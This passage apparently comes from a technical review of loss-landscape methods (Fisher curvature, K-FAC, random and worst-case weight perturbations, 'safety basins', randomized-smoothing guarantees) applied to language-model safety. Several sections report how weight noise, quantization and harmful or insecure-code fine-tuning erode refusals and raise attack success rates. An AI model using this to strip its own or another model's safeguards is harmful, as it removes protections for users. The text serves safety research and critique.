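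This ambiguity affects the results of Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They computed the empirical Fisher with refusals as the fixed answers and found that its top eigenvalues fell about a hundredfold in most layers after safety training. They concluded that the training had made the safety geometry flatter. But in the one-score model, raising the probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the empirical Fisher a hundredfold without any change in ∇z, while the true Fisher falls only about fivefold. Their 100 test examples also came from the safety training set. Training on those refusals pushes their gradients toward zero, so some fall was to be expected.

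The true Fisher is harder to estimate from samples when the model is this confident. At p = 0.99, about 99% of its value comes from the compliant answer, which the model gives only 1% of the time. A sample of 100 answers contains no compliant one about 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher. Dangel and colleagues describe an exact method that averages over all possible answers, but it needs one backward pass through the network per output score, which is usually too much computation for a language model with 100,000 possible tokens.

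### K-FAC step by step

The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million weights, so its block of F has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this block with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or about 34 million entries. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* as a way to train networks faster.

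The method exploits the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W. Let b be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then simply baᵀ. K-FAC proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on an input and store a.
2. Sample an answer from the model, backpropagate its log-probability, and store b.
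3. Repeat for many inputs, and average aaᵀ into a matrix A and bbᵀ into a matrix B.
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and B separately.
5. Pair each eigenvector u of B with each eigenvector v of A. The matrix uvᵀ is a direction in which W can move, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

If step 2 used the dataset's answer instead of a sampled one, K-FAC would estimate the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues note that third parties have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, so a study that reports using K-FAC may have used either version.

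Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 weight matrix, output-gradient eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, and input eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1. The layer has four weights, so it has four K-FAC directions.

| Output-gradient eigenvalue | Input eigenvalue | Curvature | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01% |

The largest eigenvalue of each factor is 100 times the smallest, so the largest product is 10,000 times the smallest. The weights can therefore move 100 times as far in the flattest direction as in the sharpest before the KL divergence reaches a given small value. Merullo and colleagues rank directions by these products. When they edit a language model, they keep the sharpest directions that together account for 60% of a layer's total curvature. In the example, this rule would keep one of the four directions.

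Step 3 is an approximation. The exact curvature along uvᵀ is the average of (b · u)²(a · v)², whereas K-FAC averages the two factors separately and then multiplies the averages. The results are equal if the factors are uncorrelated across examples. Dangel and colleagues list cases in which K-FAC recovers a layer's block exactly, such as when the dataset has a single example or when the network has only linear layers and is trained with squared error.

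The error can be large for a mechanism that operates only on rare inputs. Suppose (a · v)² and (b · u)² both equal 1 on the 1% of prompts that are harmful and 0 on the rest. The exact curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Computing A and B on harmful prompts alone removes this error, and both methods then give 1.

A language model applies each weight matrix at every token position, so the gradient for a passage is a sum of products baᵀ over positions. As a further approximation, Merullo and colleagues pool about 20 million tokens and average over positions as if each were a separate example, which drops the products of terms from different positions.

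### Estimation pitfalls

Each example adds one product ssᵀ to the average, and each product has rank one. A matrix averaged from 100 examples therefore has rank at most 100, even for a layer with 17 million weights. If the 100 gradients were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the matrix would have 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues and millions of zero eigenvalues. It would look extremely low-rank, although none of the 100 directions would be more important than the others.

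Springer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both used 100 examples. The eigenvalues drop to zero after the hundredth because of this sample size, so the drop is not evidence about the model, but a steep decline within the first hundred can be. Guo and colleagues measure that decline by dividing the sum of the leading eigenvalues by the sum of the top 64, which overstates the leading eigenvalues' share of the whole spectrum. More examples would show how much curvature lies in the remaining directions.

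K-FAC's estimate can have a higher rank for the same amount of data. If each of 100 examples contributes one input vector a and one output gradient b, A and B each have rank at most 100, but their Kronecker product can have rank 10,000. The extra directions come from the assumption that inputs and output gradients are unrelated, not from additional data.

Near-identical answers also concentrate the spectrum, because similar answers tend to have similar gradients. Refusals, for example, tend to use the same few phrases. Suppose 100 refusals have gradients of length 1, and every pair of gradients has cosine c. The top eigenvalue then accounts for c + (1 − c)/100 of the total. For c = 0.5, that is 50.5%, and each of the other 99 eigenvalues accounts for 0.5%. The top eigenvector points along the average gradient, which is the direction that most quickly makes the standard refusal more or less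 likely.

This effect is partly specific to the empirical Fisher, which equals the covariance of the gradients plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself. The true Fisher lacks the second term because the gradients average to zero over the model's own answers. It can still be concentrated if the same score controls refusal on every harmful prompt, but that concentration would come from the model, not the reference answers. Guo and colleagues compare refusals with answers to science questions, which differ from refusals in both variety and subject. A harmless task with answers as uniform as the refusals would be a better control.

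Estimating the Fisher matrix one block at a time ignores interactions between layers. Suppose the weights a and b in the two-weight model with output ab belong to two successive layers. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1. A block-wise estimate keeps only the two diagonal entries, so it gives a curvature of 1 in every direction instead of 2 along the sharp direction and 0 along the flat one. This limitation applies to K-FAC as Merullo and colleagues use it, and to the safety estimates of Springer and Guo and their colleagues.

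Springer and colleagues add another approximation by compressing each block's gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. The projection roughly preserves the angles between gradients, so it should also roughly preserve the leading eigenvalues. But it adds an error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to the cosine between nearly perpendicular vectors. In a block with 17 million weights, the typical cosine between two random directions is only about 0.00024. The error is therefore too large to tell whether a fine-tuning update's cosine with a given sensitive direction is as small as a random step's or fifty times larger.

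## Random perturbations: what happens in a typical direction

The Hessian and the Fisher matrix describe the effects of small changes to the weights. To measure the effects of larger changes, researchers add random noise to the weights and rerun a benchmark. This works for any score, including pass/fail scores, whose derivatives are uninformative.

### The procedure

1. Draw an independent Gaussian random number for every weight. Together these numbers form a random direction.
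2. Multiply the direction by a noise scale.
3. Add the result to the trained weights and run the benchmark.
4. Repeat at other scales along the same direction, and then along other directions.

Researchers do step 2 differently. Chen and colleagues multiply the whole direction by one number, so every weight receives noise with the same standard deviation. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) scale the noise in each layer separately, so that its length is α times the length of that layer's weight vector. With α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length.

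Suppose typical weights are 0.1 in one layer and 0.01 in another. Global noise of 0.005 changes the first layer by 5% and the second by 50%, while per-layer noise with α = 0.05 changes both by 5%. Per-layer scaling makes models easier to compare, because in many networks we can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the output. Because α is relative to the size of each layer's weights, we can't compare it directly with a global noise scale.

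### What a few directions can establish

Chen and colleagues plotted one random direction per model because different directions gave nearly identical curves. Peng and colleagues tried eight directions on one model and found that the average of three was close to the average of all eight. High-dimensional geometry predicts this agreement, but a few directions are weak evidence on their own.

If all n random directions tested leave the score intact, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives 99% confidence that the share of all directions that would do so is at least 0.005^(1/n). (The bound uses 0.005 instead of 0.01 because it splits the 1% error between a lower and an upper limit.) This lower limit is only 17% for three directions and 59% for ten. Raising it to 90% takes 51 directions that all leave the score intact.

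Chen and colleagues conclude from 100,000 samples, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02. With so many samples, the bound is within half a percentage point of the observed share of unchanged directions. If the bound is just above 90%, then nearly one direction in ten changed the score.

The noise scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Along the direction it tabulates, the same model's coding score reaches zero at 0.006, and its safety score stays perfect only up to 0.001. In describing the test, the paper also gives scales of at most 0.003 for the strict criterion. It reports an average safety score of at least 0.9 at 0.003, a weaker claim that fits the rest of the data better.

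Even a bound of 99.99% would not cover directions that random noise almost never samples, such as the worst-case and fine-tuning directions that Chen and colleagues also study. The bound applies only to the kind of noise tested, so a result for global noise can't be applied to per-layer noise.

### The safety basin and VISAGE

Peng and colleagues perturbed four open-weight chat models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. At each point they sent the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. The attack success rate stayed near its original level over a range of α, which they named the "safety basin", and then jumped, almost like a step function. All four models had a basin, but its width and depth varied, and a larger model had a wider one.

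They summarize a basin with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE is the average of (100 − attack success rate) over α between −0.5 and 0.5, counting only points where the attack success rate is below 100.

The attack success rate is in percent, and the final score averages three random directions.

The condition at the end of the formula can give basins of different widths the same score. Suppose one model refuses everything up to |α| = 0.1 and nothing beyond, while another refuses everything up to 0.4 and nothing beyond. Taken literally, the formula gives both models 100, although the second basin is four times as wide. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

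The score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. An early Mistral 7B chat model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. Peng and colleagues also report two scores for the same Vicuna model with its default prompt, 73.3 and 77.4, so a gap of a few points between models may mean little.

VISAGE is meant to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85.3, higher than Vicuna. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of AdvBench requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. The model with the higher score did lose less safety, as predicted, but the comparison covers only two models, and both lost nearly all their safety.

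Other points in the basin are sometimes safer than the original weights. When tested without the system prompt, some perturbed copies of a Vicuna model refused more requests than the original did. Jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, often failed on slightly perturbed models. Of six tested against Llama 2, four worked on the original weights, and fewer worked on some perturbed copies. This suggests that such prompts depend on details of the exact weights, and that random noise can disrupt attacks as well as refusals.

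### Plateaus in knowledge, math and code

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was unique to safety, because scores on three subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, declined gradually from the start. Chen and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on MMLU, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), HumanEval and AdvBench, and found plateaus for capabilities too. They attribute the difference to scoring. They marked the models' written answers right or wrong, whereas they say Peng and colleagues scored capabilities by likelihood.

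In Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score stayed at 0.76 and the math score at 0.84 up to noise of 0.0015. In both the Qwen and Llama models, coding scores stayed steady over a narrower range of noise than general knowledge scores did. Safety scores stayed steady over as wide a range as general knowledge scores in those two models, but over a much narrower range in the Mistral model. The order in which behaviors fail under random noise therefore depends on the model, and safety is not always the first to fail.

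Chen and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had hardly any plateau, and its score changed smoothly. The 32-billion-weight model tolerated almost twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion-weight one. It tolerated roughly four times the distance in weight space, because a perturbation with the same noise per weight is about 2.1 times as long in the larger model. Plateaus were wider on easier tests.

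### Why pass/fail scores have cliffs

A simple model shows how a smooth change in likelihood can produce a plateau and a cliff. Suppose that at each step the correct token has one rival and scores 4 higher. Noise in the weights shifts this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s, which is proportional to the size of the noise. The network always outputs the higher-scoring token, and a 100-token answer is wrong if any token is wrong. If the shifts are independent across tokens, the results are as follows.

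| Standard deviation of the shift, s | Average loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.086 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 9.1% | under 0.01% |

The loss starts to rise immediately, in proportion to s² when s is small. The share of wrong tokens stays close to zero at first. It equals the probability that a Gaussian variable falls more than 4/s standard deviations below its mean, and all derivatives of this probability are zero at s = 0. Once the share becomes noticeable, even a small error rate per token makes a long answer almost certain to fail.

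In real answers, a changed word often does no harm, which lengthens the plateau. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions. If the correct tokens lead by different amounts on different questions, the model fails them at different noise levels and its average score declines more gradually. Harmful requests may vary less in this respect because models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways. That could make the safety cliff steeper than the others, though neither paper tested this explanation.

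### Noise, rounding and attack success

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) perturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways. They added Gaussian noise to all its weights, added noise to its activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input), and quantized it (stored its numbers with fewer bits). Three judges scored the responses to harmful requests: a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, the safety model Llama Guard 3, and a check for standard refusal openings. They also measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on ordinary text. Activation noise raised attack success according to all three judges, but the table omits this result because activation noise doesn't change the weights.

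| Perturbation | Perplexity | Attack success: HarmBench | Attack success: Llama Guard | Attack success: refusal openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

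Liu and colleagues do not state the unit of the noise scale. It must be much smaller than a standard deviation of 1, because noise that large would far exceed the weights, which are typically a few hundredths in size.

Attack success was already higher at the smallest noise level in the table. This does not rule out a basin, because perplexity had risen by a quarter at that level and a plateau may have ended at a lower one. According to all three judges, quantizing only the weights raised attack success more than noise of scale 1 did, although it raised perplexity less. Rounding errors depend on the weights, so a model's tolerance of random noise may not predict its safety after quantization.

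Quantizing the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct did not raise attack success according to any of the three judges. Adding noise of scale 2 raised it according to two judges and lowered it according to the third. When Liu and colleagues quantized the weights and also stored the activations in 4 bits, perplexity rose above 3,000, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text. The attack success rate was then 100% according to the refusal check, 72% according to Llama Guard, and 0% according to the HarmBench classifier. The scores differ this much because a model that writes nonsense neither refuses nor gives useful help.

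Peng and colleagues also looked for refusal phrases, so part of the cliff at the edge of their safety basin could be a general breakdown of the model instead of a loss of refusal. They report that responses were still fluent where attack success was high, which suggests that refusal failed first over at least part of the range.

### Perturbed copies that beat the original

A plateau in a benchmark score suggests that nothing much changes nearby. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found more variety. They added noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and many copies of the larger models did better than the original on some task. They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation ε improves a score s by at least a margin m:

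δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

This density rose with model size at every margin tested. Among 500 perturbed copies of the smallest model, none matched the original on grade-school math, and 8% matched it on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For the largest model, 64% of the copies matched the original on grade-school math and 60% on Countdown.

The last two figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Suppose noise changes 20 answers on a 200-question test, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. The copy will then match or beat the original 59% of the time by chance alone. It will gain at least five percentage points only about 2% of the time, so densities at larger margins are better evidence of real improvement.

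Gan and Isola's second measure, spectral discordance, shows whether the same copies do well on every task. They rank the copies on each of seven tasks, compute the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtract the average correlation from 1. If the correlations among three tasks are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the average is 0.2 and the discordance is 0.8. A value of 0 means the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 means the correlations average 0. With seven tasks, the maximum is 7/6.

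Discordance also rose with size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, better at some tasks and worse at others. Part of the rise may have another cause. In a small model, noise of 0.005 damages every skill, and the most damaged copies rank low on all tasks, which lowers discordance. In a large model on its plateau, the true differences between copies are small, so chance affects their rankings more. Chance errors on separate tests are unrelated, so they push discordance toward 1 even if no copy is a specialist.

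Selecting copies on one set of questions and testing them on another gives stronger evidence. Gan and Isola made 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model, picked the 50 that did best on 200 training problems, and let them vote on new math problems. The group got 86.7% right. About 60% of the gain over the original model, or 19.0 percentage points, came from problems that the original had solved but written in the wrong format. The other 12.3 points came from problems that it had answered incorrectly. Voting also contributed to the gain, so the 12.3 points don't measure how much better any single copy reasons. In a separate test with a different training method, voting over repeated answers raised the smallest model's math score from 42.6% to 61.2%.

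These gains are compatible with a flat pretraining loss because that loss averages over many tasks, and the slopes of the individual tasks can cancel out.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, explain how random noise can find such slopes among billions of weights. If a task's loss has a gradient of length G, the best of N copies with noise σ improves it by about

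σG√(2 ln N),

as long as the loss is nearly linear over that distance. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Noise in a larger model is closer to perpendicular to the gradient, but it is also longer, and the two effects cancel. A direction perpendicular to the gradient gets only an ordinary random push, however many copies we try.

On average, curvature raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. This increase grows faster with σ than the reduction from the slope does, which limits how far a perturbation can go and still lower the loss. In the million-weight model from earlier, which has a gradient of length 0.1, the slope lowers the loss of the best of 1,000 copies by about 0.00037 per unit of distance, while curvature raises it by 0.0055 times the squared distance. Beyond a distance of about 0.07, the increase is larger than the reduction.

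Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko located this limit in Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing steps of equal length in opposite directions. Half the difference between the two losses gives the effect of the slope, and their average minus the original loss gives the effect of curvature. The slope dominated at noise of about 0.0001, and larger random steps did harm. At that noise level, selecting and combining the best copies raised accuracy on a set of yes/no questions by about 10 percentage points. On another benchmark, where curvature dominated, the search produced nothing useful. Gan and Isola used noise 50 times as large, which fits their finding that no copy of this smallest model matched the original on math.

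Gan and Isola's noise level, 0.005, is less destructive for the 32-billion-weight model than for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about half its coding score at that level in Chen and colleagues' results. The larger model tolerates nearly twice as much noise, so 0.005 for it is roughly equivalent to 0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B, which kept most of its coding score at 0.0025.

### Does longer pretraining widen the basin?

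*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that more pretraining makes a model more sensitive to noise. (This is a different paper from the Springer paper on alignment collapse discussed earlier.) By contrast, Chen and colleagues report that the basin widens during pretraining, and suggest that training past the point where the loss stops improving may make a model more robust.

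| | Springer, Goyal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 to 90 million weights, mainly 30 million | GPT-2 with 127 million weights |
| Training tokens per weight | About 130 to 4,300 for the main model | Up to about 160 |
| Models compared | Separate runs, each ending with a learning rate of zero | Stages of one run |
| Noise | Scaled to the spread of the weights at initialization | The same for every weight |
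| Measure | Rise in perplexity | Width of the loss curve |

The most important difference is the amount of training. A common guideline for making the best use of computing power is to train on 20 tokens per weight. Chen and colleagues trained on eight times that amount, which is close to where the other study's main model starts. A basin could widen up to about that point and narrow afterward, in which case both teams would be right about the range they examined.

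The measures could also produce opposite trends from the same model. Chen and colleagues usually rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 before plotting it. Suppose increasing noise raises an early checkpoint's loss from 6 to 10 and a later checkpoint's from 3 to 10. If a small amount of noise adds 0.4 to the early loss and 0.6 to the later one, the later model is more sensitive in absolute terms. But after rescaling, the rises are 0.10 and 0.09, so the later basin looks slightly wider.

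Neither the use of perplexity nor the learning rate explains why the two results disagree. A given rise in loss adds less perplexity when the starting perplexity is lower. For example, a rise of 0.1 nats adds 4.2 to a perplexity of 40 but only 2.6 to a perplexity of 25. Longer training lowers the starting perplexity, so this effect works against the trend that Springer, Goyal and colleagues found. As for the learning rate, if lowering it increases sharpness, as earlier work suggests, it should have narrowed the basin late in Chen and colleagues' run.

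Springer, Goyal and colleagues offer a mechanism for rising sensitivity to noise, based on a network of two linear layers that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Noise in one layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so each learned feature increases the loss that noise adds. With d inputs and noise γ per weight, learning a feature of strength σ reduces the original network's loss by σ² but adds 2dγ²σ to the expected increase from noise. If d = 100 and γ = 0.1, that addition is 2σ. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the noisy network's expected loss by 3, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Once the remaining features have strengths below 2, further training still improves the original network but makes its noisy copies worse. Sensitivity in this network rises from the start of training, so the mechanism can't account for a basin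 that widens early on.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the suggestion that overtraining makes models more robust conflicts with the evidence from heavily trained models, which comes mostly from very small models. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that a 1-billion-weight model performed worse if it had been pretrained on more than about 2.5 trillion tokens. They saw no such effect in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per weight.

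The ratio of training tokens to weights also complicates the finding that basins grow with model size. If all the models in a family train on the same text, the larger ones see fewer tokens per weight, and their wider basins may partly reflect less overtraining. Separating the two effects would require training models of several sizes with the same number of tokens per weight.

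## Worst-case directions and the directions training takes

Random noise almost never points in the directions where a model is most fragile, so researchers have to search for them. At a fixed distance r, the worst-case direction is the unit vector v that maximizes L(θ + r v), where L is the loss or some other measure of damage. The usual search method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start from a random perturbation of length r.
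2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights.
3. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the perturbation.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length r and return to step 2.

A pass/fail score has no useful gradient, so the search has to use gradient ascent on a smooth substitute, such as the cross-entropy loss, before the result can be scored on the benchmark.

If the model is at a minimum and the loss is exactly quadratic, the search finds the top eigenvector of the Hessian H. The gradient at a perturbation δ is then Hδ, so each round multiplies δ by I + ηH, where η is the step size, and rescales the result. This is power iteration, described earlier, applied to I + ηH instead of H.

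In a real model, the worst-case direction depends on the distance from the starting weights. Very close to them, a leftover gradient matters more than curvature. Suppose the earlier million-weight model has a gradient of length 0.1 along a flat direction. Moving a distance r raises the loss by about 0.1r along the gradient and by 500r² along a sharp eigenvector, so the gradient is the worse direction up to r = 0.0002.

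Farther from the minimum, higher derivatives also affect which direction raises the loss most. Suppose a model with two weights has the loss 5x² + 0.5y² + y⁴. The top eigenvector of the Hessian at the minimum points along x. At a distance of 1, x is also the worst-case direction, since the loss rises by 5 along x and by 1.5 along y. At a distance of 3, the worst-case direction is y, since the loss rises by 45 along x and by 85.5 along y.

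Projected gradient ascent can miss the worse direction. At a distance of 3 in this example, x is a local maximum, and small steps from about a third of random starting directions lead to it. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage possible at a given distance, and failing to find a damaging direction doesn't show that a model is robust.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions at equal length

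Chen and colleagues ran this kind of search on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights and compared the results with those for random directions of the same length. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tested the directions that fine-tuning takes. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, rescaled the difference to the same length as the random directions, and moved the model's weights along it.

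| Direction | Safety | General knowledge, math and code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Plateau, then collapse | Plateau, then collapse |
| Toward an officially fine-tuned version | Similar to random | Similar to random |
| Toward a version trained on Alpaca | Narrower plateau, steeper fall | Narrower plateau, steeper fall |
| Toward a version trained on harmful data | Rapid collapse | Little change over the same range |
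| Worst case | Collapse at the shortest distance plotted | Collapse at the shortest distance plotted |

The worst-case curves overlap completely because every score had already fallen to its minimum at the first distance plotted. The experiment therefore shows that a very damaging direction exists, but not which capability is most fragile. It also doesn't show that different skills depend on the same directions, because a model that can no longer write sentences fails every test.

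Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as moving along nearly worst-case directions. At most, this is true for safety, because the other scores did not collapse. Safety collapses rapidly along both the fine-tuning direction and the worst-case direction, but that doesn't show that the two are close together. The million-weight model, for example, has ten directions that are equally sharp but all perpendicular to each other.

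Damage limited to safety also appeared when the training data was code. Other researchers had found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along the gradient from that dataset and along the gradient from a matching set of secure code. The safety plateau was much narrower along the insecure-code gradient, while the general-knowledge plateaus were about equally wide.

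These plots extend far beyond the point where fine-tuning stopped. Noise of 0.001 per weight corresponds to a distance of about 84, but fine-tuning moved the model by 0.071 on harmful data and 3.14 on Alpaca. The curves show what would happen if the model continued in a straight line to about 1,200 times the distance of the harmful-data run, or 27 times that of the Alpaca run.

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, whose radius they put at 251. But one of the fine-tuned models they list, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by DeepSeek, lies 359 from its starting point. They also derived the radius from random directions, and their results show that it is too large for the harmful direction.

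They also argue that benign fine-tuning can do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model. Their measurements on GPT-2 contradict this when the weights move equally far. Noise of 0.005 per weight raised the loss on the pretraining text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised it to 3.51 while moving the weights a hundredth as far, if the units in their table are right.

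A weaker claim is that models that tolerate more noise forget less during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights at every step of pretraining. At a noise level of 0.035, the resulting model had a loss of 3.52, compared with 7.41 for an ordinary model. It also forgot less when fine-tuned.

Noise tolerance is an unreliable predictor of forgetting, since the pattern did not hold for models trained with other methods. A model trained with strong dropout, which adds noise to activations, tolerated weight noise almost as well as the weight-noise model, but its loss rose by 2.49 during fine-tuning on C4, compared with 0.73 for the weight-noise model at the same distance. A model trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against an approximate worst-case perturbation, tolerated noise less well than either, but its loss rose by only 0.51.

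### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers all directions, including those that no search has found. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, and let S̄(θ) be its average over copies of the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, a distance d, then

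S̄(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues use noise of 0.003 and an average safety score of 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score stays above 0.5 only for moves shorter than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
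| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 (the run on harmful data) | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

In a model with 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 260. The figure of 251 is for seven billion weights. The model tolerates random moves about 68,000 times as long as the move the guarantee covers.

The gap is so large because noise of length 260 typically moves the weights only 0.003 along any one direction. Suppose a model scores 1 until it has moved 0.0038 along one direction and 0 beyond that, and movement in other directions has no effect. One noisy copy in ten crosses the boundary, so the average score is 0.9. If fine-tuning moves the model to the boundary, half the noisy copies fail. This example meets the bound exactly, so the average score alone can't support a stronger guarantee.

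Chen and colleagues list the radius of the guaranteed region as 0.01. At that distance, a starting average score of 0.9 guarantees an average score of only 0.02, and guaranteeing one above 0.5 would require a starting average of about 0.9996. Even if all 100,000 sampled answers were safe, the radius would grow only to about 0.012 under the Clopper-Pearson bound from the last section.

The theorem would cover the run on harmful data only if the model still averaged 0.9 with noise of 0.055 added to every weight. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score falls to zero with noise of just 0.006. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning moves the weights outside the guaranteed region, but say that the limit matters only along the worst-case direction. This is true, but it means that the theorem doesn't explain why benign fine-tuning preserves a model's skills.

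The theorem shows only that, within a distance of 0.0038, no choice of fine-tuning data can push the average safety score of the noisy copies below 0.5. It doesn't guarantee anything about the fine-tuned model without noise, which could score zero while the noisy copies score well. To get this protection, a developer would have to add noise before deployment, and someone with access to the weights could leave the noise out or train for longer.

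### How sharp are the directions that training takes?

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the Fisher curvature along the paths of real training runs. It divides the curvature along each weight change by the average curvature along random directions at the same starting point, and calls this ratio leverage. The calculation uses about 51,000 tokens of web, chat, math and code text and needs no K-FAC approximation.

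The measurements cover several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning makes given answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model generates its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training stage | Distance, as a share of the weights' length | Leverage |
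|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | Roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

In the million-weight model, random directions have an average curvature of 0.011. A direction with a leverage of 700 would have a curvature of about 7.7, and would need only 0.8% of its squared length in the ten sharp directions to reach it. The worst-case direction would have a leverage of about 91,000. Reinforcement learning can therefore follow directions far sharper than random ones without coming near the worst case.

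The pretraining result is surprising because hundreds of thousands of optimizer steps produced a direction with about the same curvature as noise. Shiromani explains it with a model of training near a minimum. The random choice of training batches moves the weights more in sharp directions, but the slope also pulls them back more strongly there. So with learning rate η and batch size B, the variance of the weights settles at η/(2B) in every direction. The explanation works best for prose, since some long stretches of pretraining had a leverage of up to 25 on math and code text.

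Much of the difference in leverage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes from how far each moves the weights. In controlled runs, the leverage of supervised fine-tuning fell steadily as the weights moved farther, while the leverage of reinforcement learning stayed roughly constant. At equal distances, the released models trained with reinforcement learning had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a supervised run on a model of similar size.

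The flat trend in leverage fits another finding about reinforcement learning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during training. The line typically explained about 80% of the variation under reinforcement learning and 40% under supervised fine-tuning. A model that keeps moving in nearly the same direction should have nearly constant leverage, as long as the curvature doesn't change.

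A move with high leverage can still change behavior very little if it is short, because the quadratic formula multiplies curvature by the squared distance. If random directions are equally sharp at both starting points, a move of 0.1% with a leverage of 700 changes the outputs less than a hundredth as much as a move of 15% with a leverage of 5.5.

### Principal directions are not sharp directions

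These measurements seem to conflict with an influential account of reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards avoids a layer's principal directions and moves through regions of low curvature, while supervised fine-tuning does the opposite.

The singular value decomposition expresses a weight matrix W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term multiplies the part of the input along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The principal directions are the directions with the largest singular values.

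Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after training in several ways:

- They measured how far the leading singular directions had rotated and how much the singular values had changed. Both changes were small after reinforcement learning and larger after supervised fine-tuning.
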